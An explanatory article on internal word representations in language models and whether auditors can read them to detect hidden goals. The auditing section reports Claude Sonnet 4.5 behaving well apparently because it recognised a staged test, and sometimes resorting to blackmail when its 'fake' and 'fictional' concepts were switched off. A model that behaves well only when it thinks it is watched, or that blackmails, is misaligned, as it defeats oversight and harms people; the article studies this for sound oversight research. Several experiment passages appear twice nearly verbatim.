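# Do language models have an internal lexicon, and can overseers read it?

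## What would an internal lexicon be, and why would an overseer want to read it?

An internal lexicon is a set of word-level states that a language model forms, beyond the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argued that models have one, based on experiments in which models rebuilt whole words from pieces. The name comes from psycholinguistics, where the mental lexicon is a speaker's knowledge of words. If a model's internal states correspond to words, people who audit AI systems for hidden goals might be able to read those states and rely less on what the model writes about itself.

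### Tokens, and why words come apart

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each possible next token. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers usually build a chatbot. They first pretrain the model on a huge body of text. Then they posttrain it, which means training it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

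Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents* that a vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, because people keep coining new ones. Most developers therefore use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large corpus, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

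A tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. It splits them by frequency, without regard to meaning. In an example from Kaplan and colleagues, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", and "happy" is not among the tokens. A typo can turn a familiar word into different tokens. Splitting is also why models, until recently, could not count the r's in "strawberry", since they received the word as a few numbered chunks rather than as letters.

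The model learns none of this, because developers settle the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before the model processes any data. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) distinguishes the number of bytes, which is a property of the text, from the number of tokens and the size of the vocabulary, which are properties of the tokenizer. A token vocabulary therefore results from an engineering choice, whereas an internal lexicon, if there is one, would be something the model acquired in training. It could contain entries for words that have no token of their own and lack entries for tokens that are only meaningless fragments.

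### The residual stream, and concepts as directions

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this stage "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about deposits. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that add information from the context, so by the end the two vectors for "bank" differ a great deal.

At every position in the text the model keeps one such running vector, the residual stream. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it in its research paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* as a shared memory for all the layers. Each layer adds two things to it. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block works on the vector at a single position. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, the vector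 that leaves is roughly

*h*′ = *h* + *a* + *f*

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *f* that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores determine the next token.

This layout suggests that a whole-word state would sit in the residual stream at the last fragment, the first place where all the pieces can be combined. When the model processes "appiness", attention can bring in information about "un" and "h" from the two positions before it. Researchers call combining fragments into one word-level state "detokenization".

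A state is a vector, and the usual working hypothesis is that a concept is a direction in the space of such vectors. A vector *v* of length one that points in this direction is called a concept vector. The product *v*·*h* measures how far the activation *h* extends in that direction, and so how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) goes through the standard example in detail, a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", to text in several languages and even to pictures. It responded only weakly to related things, such as similar bridges.

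The bridge is a favourable example because it matches a human concept. Beckmann and Queloz caution that many learned directions will not match one, since training favours any distinction that improves prediction, whether or not people have a word for it.

### Five tools

Most of the evidence in this field comes from a handful of methods, and they support conclusions of different strength.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet ...", the next verb should be "are", and a probe might predict from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that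 spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

The **logit lens** needs no extra training. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix as though that layer were the last, which yields a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and in early layers, where they do not, the list is often gibberish. (The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of coordinates.)

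The remaining three tools change the model's states, so they can show what a state does. In **activation patching**, a researcher copies a vector from one run of the model into another and watches the output. **Steering** adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge direction and asked the model for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it named the Golden Gate Bridge. **Ablation** removes a concept, in the simplest case by subtracting (*v*·*h*)*v* from *h*, which leaves nothing along that direction. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is much better evidence that the model used the information than any probe could provide.

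Steering a model by pushing a direction far beyond its normal range shows that the direction can change the output, but not that it does so in ordinary operation. Ablation and patching with naturally occurring vectors come closer to showing that it does.

### What psycholinguists mean by a lexicon

The idea of an internal lexicon began with the metaphor of a dictionary in the mind. Libben (2022), in *From Lexicon to Flexicon*, traces the term "mental lexicon" to the psychologist Anne Treisman and shows how much vocabulary came with the metaphor, including "lexical store", "lexical entry" and "lexical access". On this picture, a listener hears a form, finds its entry, and gets the meaning.

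An entry in a mental lexicon holds a word's grammar and sounds as well as its meaning. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* describes a common three-level scheme. The concept level places "dog" closer to "cat" than to "table", the lemma level records that "dog" is a singular noun with the plural "dogs", and the phonological level stores its sounds. In *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026), a simulation with 613 entries, perception goes from sound to lemma to concept, and production goes through the same levels in reverse.

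That is a fairly demanding standard. A lexicon in the psycholinguists' sense should serve a model both when it reads a word and when it writes one, so a vector that stands for the word only during reading would cover just perception. Another question is which words the lexicon stores. Libben recalls that in Chomsky's early theory it contained "jump" but not "jumps", "jumper" or "jumpsuit", which rules could build. Does a model hold an entry for "unhappiness", or does it work the word out afresh each time?

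Some psycholinguists doubt that the mind contains a dictionary. Jeffrey Elman questioned whether lexical knowledge needs a separate lexicon at all. Libben objects that a dictionary seems to require a reader inside the head, who would also need explaining. He prefers to treat words as things people do. The objection is weaker for language models, because later layers do the "reading" through arithmetic that anyone with the weights can inspect. It is still a useful warning, because finding an entry does not explain what the rest of the model does with it.

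Kaplan and colleagues say only that the process in models might resemble the human one. They call the lexicon "soft" because several vectors may combine to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The most modest claim is that models form internal states that represent whole words. The word-recognition experiments of Kaplan and colleagues bear directly on this claim. It could be true and still have little to do with thought, since a model might combine the pieces of "unhappiness" only to read the sentence.

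A bolder claim is that a model reasons with a limited stock of word-like concepts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind, from experiments in which swapping one unspoken word for another inside the model changed its answers. This evidence shouldn't be counted as more support for the whole-word claim, because the two lines of work measure different things. The basic J-lens picks out concepts that correspond to single tokens, while Kaplan and colleagues are most interested in words that have no token of their own. A model could reassemble thousands of rare words and reason with a much smaller set of common ones. It could also do a good part of its reasoning in states that no word fits.

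The boldest claim is that the concepts combine into a language of thought, a system of mental representation whose parts fit together by rules, as words do in sentences. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea famous as a theory of human minds. One argument for it is that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Both thoughts use the concepts *Jerry*, *Paul* and *love*, so the system must also represent who loves whom. Millière and Buckner review evidence that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can learn to represent which item fills which role, but they consider it still debatable whether this amounts to a language of thought.

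The difference matters in practice for an auditor. The same readout of *user*, *developer* and *deceive* could appear when the model is registering that the user is trying to deceive the developer, or when the model is preparing to deceive one of them itself.

### What an auditor wants from it

An auditor of a model's goals and values wants to know what the model will pursue, including in situations that nobody has tested. Asking the model is the easiest method, but its answers are poor evidence. Posttraining favours answers that sound helpful, honest and harmless, so the model is likely to describe itself that way whether or not the description is true.

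Watching behaviour is better, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive in a staged scenario that gave it the chance. When Anthropic switched off the model's internal patterns for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes resorted to blackmail. At least some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, which the transcript alone would not have revealed.

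Probes can examine a model's internals, but each one detects only what somebody chose to look for. A readable vocabulary could reveal something the auditor had not thought of. For example, an unexpected *secretly* during a routine coding task would give an auditor reason to investigate, even if they had not suspected sabotage.

An overseer needs more evidence to get from a lead to a conclusion about the model's goals. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for developing a weapon. It might plausibly become active because a user has asked about weapons, because the model is about to refuse, or because the model is trying to develop one. Only the last would be a goal. The label also may not fit what the direction does elsewhere, because a researcher chose it by looking at examples.

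A reliable reading of goals therefore needs six conditions to hold:

1. **Definite units:** the model has a definite set of concepts for someone to read.
2. **Shared meaning:** those concepts mean what the human words for them mean.
3. **Coverage:** whatever drives the model's behaviour lies in the readable part.
4. **A faithful reader:** the method that turns activations into words reports them accurately.
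5. **Recoverable attitudes:** the reading shows whether the model wants a content, believes it or merely considers it.
6. **Stability under training:** the mapping from states to words survives further training.

How strictly an auditor needs all six depends on whether they want to raise an alarm or clear the model. One suspicious concept may be enough to raise an alarm if ablating it changes what the model does, even if the reader misses much else. Clearing a model is far harder, because an empty readout is as consistent with bad goals that the reader cannot detect as it is with no bad goals.

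Kaplan and colleagues split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into two to five random pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed them to the model after 100 tokens of ordinary text. If the model rebuilds the word, its state at "ts" should come to resemble the vector for "cats". They measured this with a variant of the logit lens that uses the model's input vectors, because they wanted to identify the word the model was reading, not the word it would write next.

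At layer 15, the nearest vector belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were nearest in at least one layer. Counting a match at any layer gives each word 32 chances, but with 32,000 tokens to choose from, luck would explain almost none of these matches. The share fell after the peak, possibly because the state at that position starts to encode a prediction of the next token.

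Typos make a harder test, since the fragments can spell the word wrong. "Develoment", for example, is split into "de", "vel" and "oment". The model's internal state matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer.

Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed the same pattern, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extend the evidence to much larger models in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They split 500 single-token words in two, such as "air" and "port", in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to keep the concept in mind, followed this with a neutral sentence about the capital of France, and averaged the activations over that sentence rather than reading them at the word itself. The result matched the intact word's J-lens direction in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, while vectors made directly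 from the fragments matched it in at most 66.8%. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing among 500 words is much easier than choosing among a whole vocabulary, but they do show that the rebuilt word is still represented at later positions in the text.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by feeding questions to three models one character at a time. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell by only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points, and the researchers could read about 96% of the usual tokens from the model's activations. They then subtracted each such token's direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in the early layers but hardly changed when they started in the late ones, as if the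 model had already used the words by then. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers made fewer words recoverable.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models work from rebuilt words rather than directly from characters, but their comparison between models complicates this a little. Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt more of the tokens than Qwen2.5 7B on every benchmark, yet it lost over 30 points of accuracy, while Qwen lost at most 9.1. Either Qwen represents many of its words in a form that the measure does not detect, or it does not need some of them.

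Models can also form part of a word before the whole. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to parts of words in 14 languages, mainly with the model Qwen3 30B. The model receives the name "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at "ay" in the first layer and the full name at "la" in the fifth. Such prefixes appeared before the whole word in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

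This matters most for languages that tokenizers encode inefficiently. Odia, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, new tokens built from words the model itself reconstructs from fragments score about 20 points higher than tokens made in the usual ways. Mehta and colleagues infer that the lexicon builds up through smaller units, rather than simply containing or lacking a word. If that is right, it would be unclear where an inventory of a model's words should stop, because "Lay", an intermediate step toward "Layla", would qualify for an entry about as well as "Layla" does.

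## Do models build whole words from fragments, and do they look them up?

The most modest of the three claims is that models form states for whole words. Kaplan and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Later experiments, some on much larger models, mostly support their finding that models rebuild words from fragments. Researchers still disagree about whether models look up each word in some kind of store or compute it from its pieces every time.

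### Telling words from nonwords

A model with an internal lexicon should process real words differently from strings that only look like words. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its position within the word, so the "ing" of "directing" could only end a nonword. They recorded the activation at the last token of every word and nonword, then used a simple classifier that labels a new activation based on the four nearest labelled ones.

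In the first layers, the classifier did little better than chance. Words and nonwords became more distinct between layers 2 and 6, and at layer 13 the classifier was right 89% of the time. Its mistakes included classifying rare words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords, and nonwords with familiar parts, such as "nonwith", as words.

To check whether the classifier had only picked up which tokens often follow each other, the team repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words. The tokens up to that point appear together just as often, but the word isn't complete. Accuracy fell to 61%. The last token has one more join between tokens behind it, which gives the classifier one more chance to detect an odd combination, but this can explain at most part of the drop. Of the real words, 53% had only two tokens and therefore one join. If the nonwords had the same mix of lengths, a classifier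 that scored 61% on the two-token items could not have exceeded about 80% overall.

This evidence still comes only from a probe, and a model could encode that it has just read a word without encoding which word it was.

### Recovering the word

The next experiment therefore tested whether the model's internal state identifies the specific word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, such as "cats", split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to the model after 100 tokens of ordinary text. If the model rebuilds the word, its state at "ts" should come to resemble the vector for "cats". They measured this with a variant of the logit lens that uses the model's input vectors, because they wanted to know which word the model was reading, not which one it would write next.

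At layer 15, the nearest vector belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. Counting a match in any layer gives each word 32 chances, but with 32,000 tokens to choose from, chance would explain almost none of the matches. The share fell after this peak, possibly because the model then uses the state at that position to predict the next token.

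Typos are a harder test because the fragments can fail to form the correct spelling. For example, "develoment" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". The state matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer.

Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed the same pattern. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested five models, including much bigger ones, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They split 500 single-token words in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". They then told the model to keep the concept in mind, followed this with a neutral sentence about the capital of France, and took a weighted average of the activations over that sentence rather than at the word itself. The result matched the intact word's direction (as the J-lens defines it) in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases,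 while vectors made directly from the fragments matched it in at most 66.8%. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing among 500 words is much easier than choosing among a whole vocabulary. But they do show that the rebuilt word can persist in the activations at later positions in the text.

### Repeating a word from one vector

"Unhappiness" has no token of its own, so there is no existing vector to compare its hidden state with. For such words the team used Patchscopes, a framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in *Patchscopes* (2024). A researcher takes a hidden state from one run of a model, inserts it into another prompt, and reads the model's output to see what the state contains. Here the team prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state from the word's last token in place of the word itself. To succeed with "unhappiness",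 the model had to write out all three tokens from a single vector, a kind of vector it had never received as input in training.

The model repeated up to 64% of the words when given vectors from layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues take its failure on the other 22.6% as a hint that those words are missing from its lexicon. The method may equally be at fault, since a mid-layer state could hold a word in a form that doesn't work as input.

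The successes need some caution too. Gong and colleagues point to earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the patched-in information, so that the model wrote something plausible that the vector did not contain. A model that gets a strong hint of "appiness" has few words to guess from. (Readers that produce whole sentences, which descend from Patchscopes, face the same problem.)

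Kaplan and colleagues ran a more practical test, giving the rebuilt words their own tokens and checking whether the model could use them. For each new word, they took the state from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovered the word. They mapped that state into the model's input and output tables with a rotation fitted only on the existing vocabulary. They then trained two correction matrices on 20 million tokens of text, with the model itself frozen. For comparison, they made a second set of new tokens the same way, but started from the average of each word's fragments. The table gives the share of all tokens that each version of Llama 2 7B predicted correctly.

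| Text | Original model | New tokens from averaged fragments | New tokens from rebuilt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Using the rebuilt words barely reduced the model's accuracy and cut the number of tokens it had to process by 10.5 to 14.5%. Averaging the fragments' own vectors clearly reduced accuracy, most of all in Arabic. So the state at the last fragment contains information that the average lacks.

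This test also bears on the psycholinguists' standard that a lexicon should serve writing as well as reading. When one of the new words came next, the model correctly predicted its new token 40.2% of the time in Arabic but only 17.1% in English Wikipedia. Counting the old first fragment as correct too raises the English figure to 28.4%, compared with 32.2% for the original model. In general, models seem more flexible in reading than in writing. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that they can make sense of words split into non-standard pieces but are very unlikely to write them that way.

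### What happens to the fragments

A vector that lets the model write "un", "h", "appiness" might just be a packed list of those three tokens. The best evidence against this comes from Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify, from the activation at one position, the token there and the tokens just before it. At most positions this information faded gradually across layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", information about both that token and the earlier ones dropped sharply in the early layers.

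The model can still spell the word out under Patchscopes, so the information must remain in some form, even though a linear probe can no longer pick out the separate tokens. This is roughly what one would expect if the state represents the whole word and the model can regenerate the spelling from it.

Feucht and colleagues turned this effect into a score for how word-like a sequence of tokens is. For a sequence of *n* tokens that runs from position *p* to position *q*,

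ψ = [ δ(*q*, 0) + Σ ± δ(*t*, *i*) ] / (1 + 2*n*)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position *t* gives to the correct token at position *t* + *i*. The sum covers every position *t* in the sequence and, for each, the two tokens before it (*i* = −1 and −2). The sign is plus if the token at *t* + *i* lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies outside. The term δ(*q*, 0) is the same drop for the last token, probed at its own position. Dividing by the number of terms makes sequences of different lengths comparable.

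For example, the model receives "Calgary" as "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "Cal" becomes unreadable at the later positions, the score of the full sequence rises, but the score of "g", "ary" on its own falls because "Cal" is outside that sequence. The score therefore favours complete words over parts of words.

An algorithm then cuts a text into the highest-scoring pieces that don't overlap, and the multi-token pieces that appear more than once form the extracted vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. It found only about 1.6% of the multi-token words in those articles. On a more mixed collection of text, the ten highest-scoring sequences included "storm", "excursion" and a row of 72 equals signs.

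Llama 3 8B gave about 900 sequences, and only 5% of them were words or entities. Others were stock phrases such as "gold medalists" and "its population was". Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because Llama 3's token vocabulary is four times larger, so its implicit vocabulary contains more long expressions. That may be right, but the score may also respond to something other than being a word, such as how predictable a phrase is. They acknowledge that nobody has a correct list to check the results against. The erasure is good evidence that something happens to fragments in the early layers, but the score is a poor way to list a model's words.

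### How the pieces come together

The fragments sit at different positions, so attention has to bring them together. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first far more than an ordinary word attended to the token before it. From layer 3 on, it mostly attended less than an ordinary word did. The model seems to gather information from the earlier pieces in the first layers and then attend little to their positions.

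A model's weights partly show how attention finds the right pieces, without running the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the first-layer attention scores of GPT-2 small into six terms, one of which compares the two tokens regardless of position. They fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens by this term. In attention head 7, the top token was "sap", which makes "sapiens", and the second was "Al", which makes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head scored "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highly.

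Kamoda and colleagues compared this ranking across the vocabulary with how often pairs of tokens occur together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Other terms in the sum favour nearby positions, so the head attends to tokens that are both close and likely to occur with the current one. They say this explains only part of detokenization. It covers one layer of one old model and doesn't explain how the model avoids joining words that are already whole.

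*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rest of a model uses the words it rebuilds. The team fed questions to three models one character at a time. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell by only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points, and about 96% of the usual tokens were readable from its activations. The team then subtracted each such token's direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in the early layers but hardly changed when they started in late ones, perhaps because the model had already used the words. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers made fewer words recoverable.

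Yang and colleagues conclude that the models work from rebuilt words, not directly from characters, but their comparison between models complicates this a little. Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt more tokens than Qwen2.5 7B on every benchmark, yet it lost over 30 points of accuracy while Qwen lost at most 9.1. Either Qwen holds many of its words in a form the measure misses, or it doesn't need some of them.

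In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) also found stages between fragments and whole words. They applied Patchscopes to parts of words in several languages, mainly in Qwen3 30B. The model receives the name "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". They could already recover "Lay" at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name at "la" in the fifth. Prefixes like this tended to appear before the whole word in languages from English to Gujarati.

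This matters most for languages that tokenizers split into many pieces. Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, new tokens initialized from the model's own rebuilt words outperformed the usual alternatives by about 20 points. Mehta and colleagues infer that the lexicon builds words up through smaller units, rather than simply containing or lacking each word. If that is right, it is unclear where an inventory of a model's words should stop, since there is about as much reason to list "Lay", an intermediate step toward "Layla", as "Layla" itself.

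### Does the model retrieve the word or compute it?

The case for lookup starts with the feed-forward blocks. Leaving out constant terms, the output of such a block for an input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *m*ᵢ = φ(*k*ᵢ·*x*)

and φ is a simple non-linear function. Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), proposed to read this as a memory. Each *k*ᵢ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. Each *v*ᵢ is the value stored with it, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the key responds. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a block typically has about four times as many of these pairs as the residual stream has dimensions.

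If a word's fragments act as a pattern, the word itself could be among the values. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to what the feed-forward blocks add, instead of to the whole state. Their introduction reports that some block wrote the full word into the stream for 85% of the words. In the detailed results, the figure is 70% for words with typos. The word appeared in these additions a few layers before it appeared in the whole state, as one would expect if the blocks supply it.

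Next they split words at the ending, as in "eat" and "ing", and deleted the updates that decoded to the full word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates made little difference. This test is slightly circular, because they chose the updates for containing the word and then checked whether the word was still readable. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capital. It answered 88% correctly with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after they deleted the updates that contained the country's name.

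The blocks clearly matter, but Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dispute whether they work by lookup. They split single-token words into two pieces, fed them to the model, and measured success by how closely the late-layer state at the second piece resembled the state for the intact word, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. They then paired words that shared one piece, so any difference within a pair had to come from the other piece.

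"Poor" split as "po|or" succeeds, with a similarity of 0.91, while "error" split as "err|or" fails, with 0.48. The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first piece through attention. Over thousands of such pairs, copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one moved the state 53% of the way to the successful word. Doing the same with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so Layer 1 attention does much more when there is a word to assemble.

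Other pairs share the first piece, such as "folder" split as "fo|lder", which succeeds, and "food" split as "fo|od", which fails. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. In both kinds of pair, the copied activations also shifted the model's next-token predictions.

So attention brings over information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the current piece. Attention's contribution is small. Three attention heads account for most of it, and the vectors they write have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the whole word's vector.

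Busigin and Pinter argue against lookup after multiplying the feed-forward block's output at the second piece by a factor between 0 and 4. The similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor went from 0 to 1, and declined above 1. They take the absence of a step or threshold to rule out discrete retrieval from a key-value memory.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The factor scales the block's output, after any lookup would already have happened. If the block had fetched a single stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector, then three quarters, then all of it would also bring the state smoothly closer to "poor". Finding a threshold would require varying the block's input.

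No single block seems to hold the word, which is a better reason to doubt a simple dictionary. The similarity was still 0.78 with the Layer 1 block silenced, and silencing the preceding block lowered the similarity about as much. The "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues describe already allows for this, since it has several vectors per word and several layers per entry. The memory that Geva and colleagues describe does too, since its keys need not compete and many values can contribute at once, so the two accounts are more similar than they sound.

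Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". No rule leads from those pieces to a compass direction, so the model must have learned the combination and stored it in some form. It is still unclear whether "northeastern" has its own identifiable group of values or whether the same weights serve thousands of words at once. If the same few keys responded to a word however it was split, and to hardly any other word, that would be evidence that words have their own entries.

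Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and feed-forward blocks in all twelve models they examined, none with more than about 7 billion parameters. The number of layers involved varied with how a model keeps track of word order. Models that encode relative distances between tokens did most of the combining of fragments into words within one to five layers, while those that learn a vector for each absolute position took five to ten. GPT-2 learns absolute positions, so the pairing that Kamoda and colleagues found in its first layer is probably only the beginning of the process.

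### One word, two splits

The word "advanced" can be split as "ad|vanced" or "advance|d". Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B does far better with "ad|vanced", although a linguist would prefer "advance|d" because it separates the verb from its ending. After "ad|vanced", the model's predictions for the next token are nearly the same as after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance|d", it treats the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts "raft" and "iet", which would form "draft" and "diet".

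The paired experiments suggest why. Hardly any word but "advanced" ends in "vanced", so the feed-forward block can identify the word with little information from "ad". A final "d" could belong to a great many words, and the weak signal from "advance" is probably not enough to identify the right one. Likewise, the model recovered "shown" from "sh|own" but not from "show|n". It often recovered words like "eat|ing", so endings in themselves are not the problem. But it doesn't seem to store "advance" and apply a past-tense rule, as in early theories of the mental lexicon, which held that people store "jump" and derive its other forms.

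The example also shows that a failure to recover a word doesn't prove the word is missing. Llama 2 7B has a state for "advanced", but one way of splitting the word leads to it and another doesn't. The same could be true of some of the 22.6% of words that Patchscopes never recovered. But those failures are stronger evidence that a word is missing, because these words appeared in training in exactly the pieces the tokenizer produces, whereas "advance|d" would rarely if ever have appeared.

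An overseer might be able to predict such misreadings. Busigin and Pinter could predict whether the model would rebuild a word from the model's activations in an early layer. Their predictions scored 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in running text, on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Their method has a large gap because it needs an intact, single-token version of each word for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and names, for which detokenization matters most, have no such version. The attention patterns and the Patchscopes results for naturally split words are consistent with the same process, but nobody has shown with comparable control that the model builds "unhappiness" the way it builds "po|or".

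### Does a lexicon need entries?

The dispute assumes that word knowledge has to be either in an entry or in a computation that replaces one. Elman (2009), in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, argued that people may have no lexicon, even though they know a great deal about words. His model was a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back into itself and learns to predict the next word of a sentence. Each word is a stimulus that changes the internal state. The new state depends on the previous one and on the network's weights, and no part of the network is a list of entries.

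He preferred this picture because of experiments on human readers. People recognise "arena" faster after "was skating", but not after "had skated". Readers expect an object after "The children collected" but not after "The rainwater collected". They use this kind of knowledge early, while they are still working out the structure of the sentence. An entry for "skate" would therefore need to list typical places and specify which forms of the verb make them relevant. Including all such knowledge would make the entry grow without any natural limit, but excluding it would leave very little of the word's meaning in the lexicon.

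Language models fit much of this description. A word's effect on the residual stream depends on the context. The representation that resembles the bare word is strongest in the middle layers, and other information then replaces it. Libben also objects to the dictionary picture because people's vocabularies keep changing, but that matters less for a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

Elman's picture doesn't predict some results, however. When Patchscopes moves a state from one text to another, the model still treats it as the same word. Vocabulary expansion uses one such state as a permanent token in thousands of new sentences. So each of these words has a stable state that can be moved between texts, which is a good part of what people want from a lexical entry. The state need not be stored in one place, since a network could compute the same state each time.

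On this evidence, a model has a lexicon in the sense that it has a large set of word states, which it can reach from many different spellings and which later layers use. The experiments don't establish that it stores words as a list of separate records, and the evidence that it uses the same states to write words is weaker than the evidence that it uses them to read words. Auditors therefore don't yet have a list of words to search. They can test whether the model has a state for a particular word, but a negative result may only mean that they split the word in the wrong place.

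## Do unspoken words carry a model's reasoning?

Rebuilt words help a model read, but word-like states may also serve as steps in its reasoning, even when the words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They used the J-lens to find unspoken words in a model's activations, then replaced one with another to see whether the answer changed. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

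### How the J-lens works

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation. If one number in the residual stream rises slightly at a middle layer, the final vectors shift a little at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix records how much each number in the final vectors shifts for a small change in each number at the middle layer.

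For a single prompt, the matrix mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever it is doing with the concept in that sentence. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average the matrices over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all passages and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at position *t* in the chosen layer, and *z*(*t*′) is the vector at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation, the researcher computes

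lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Jh*))

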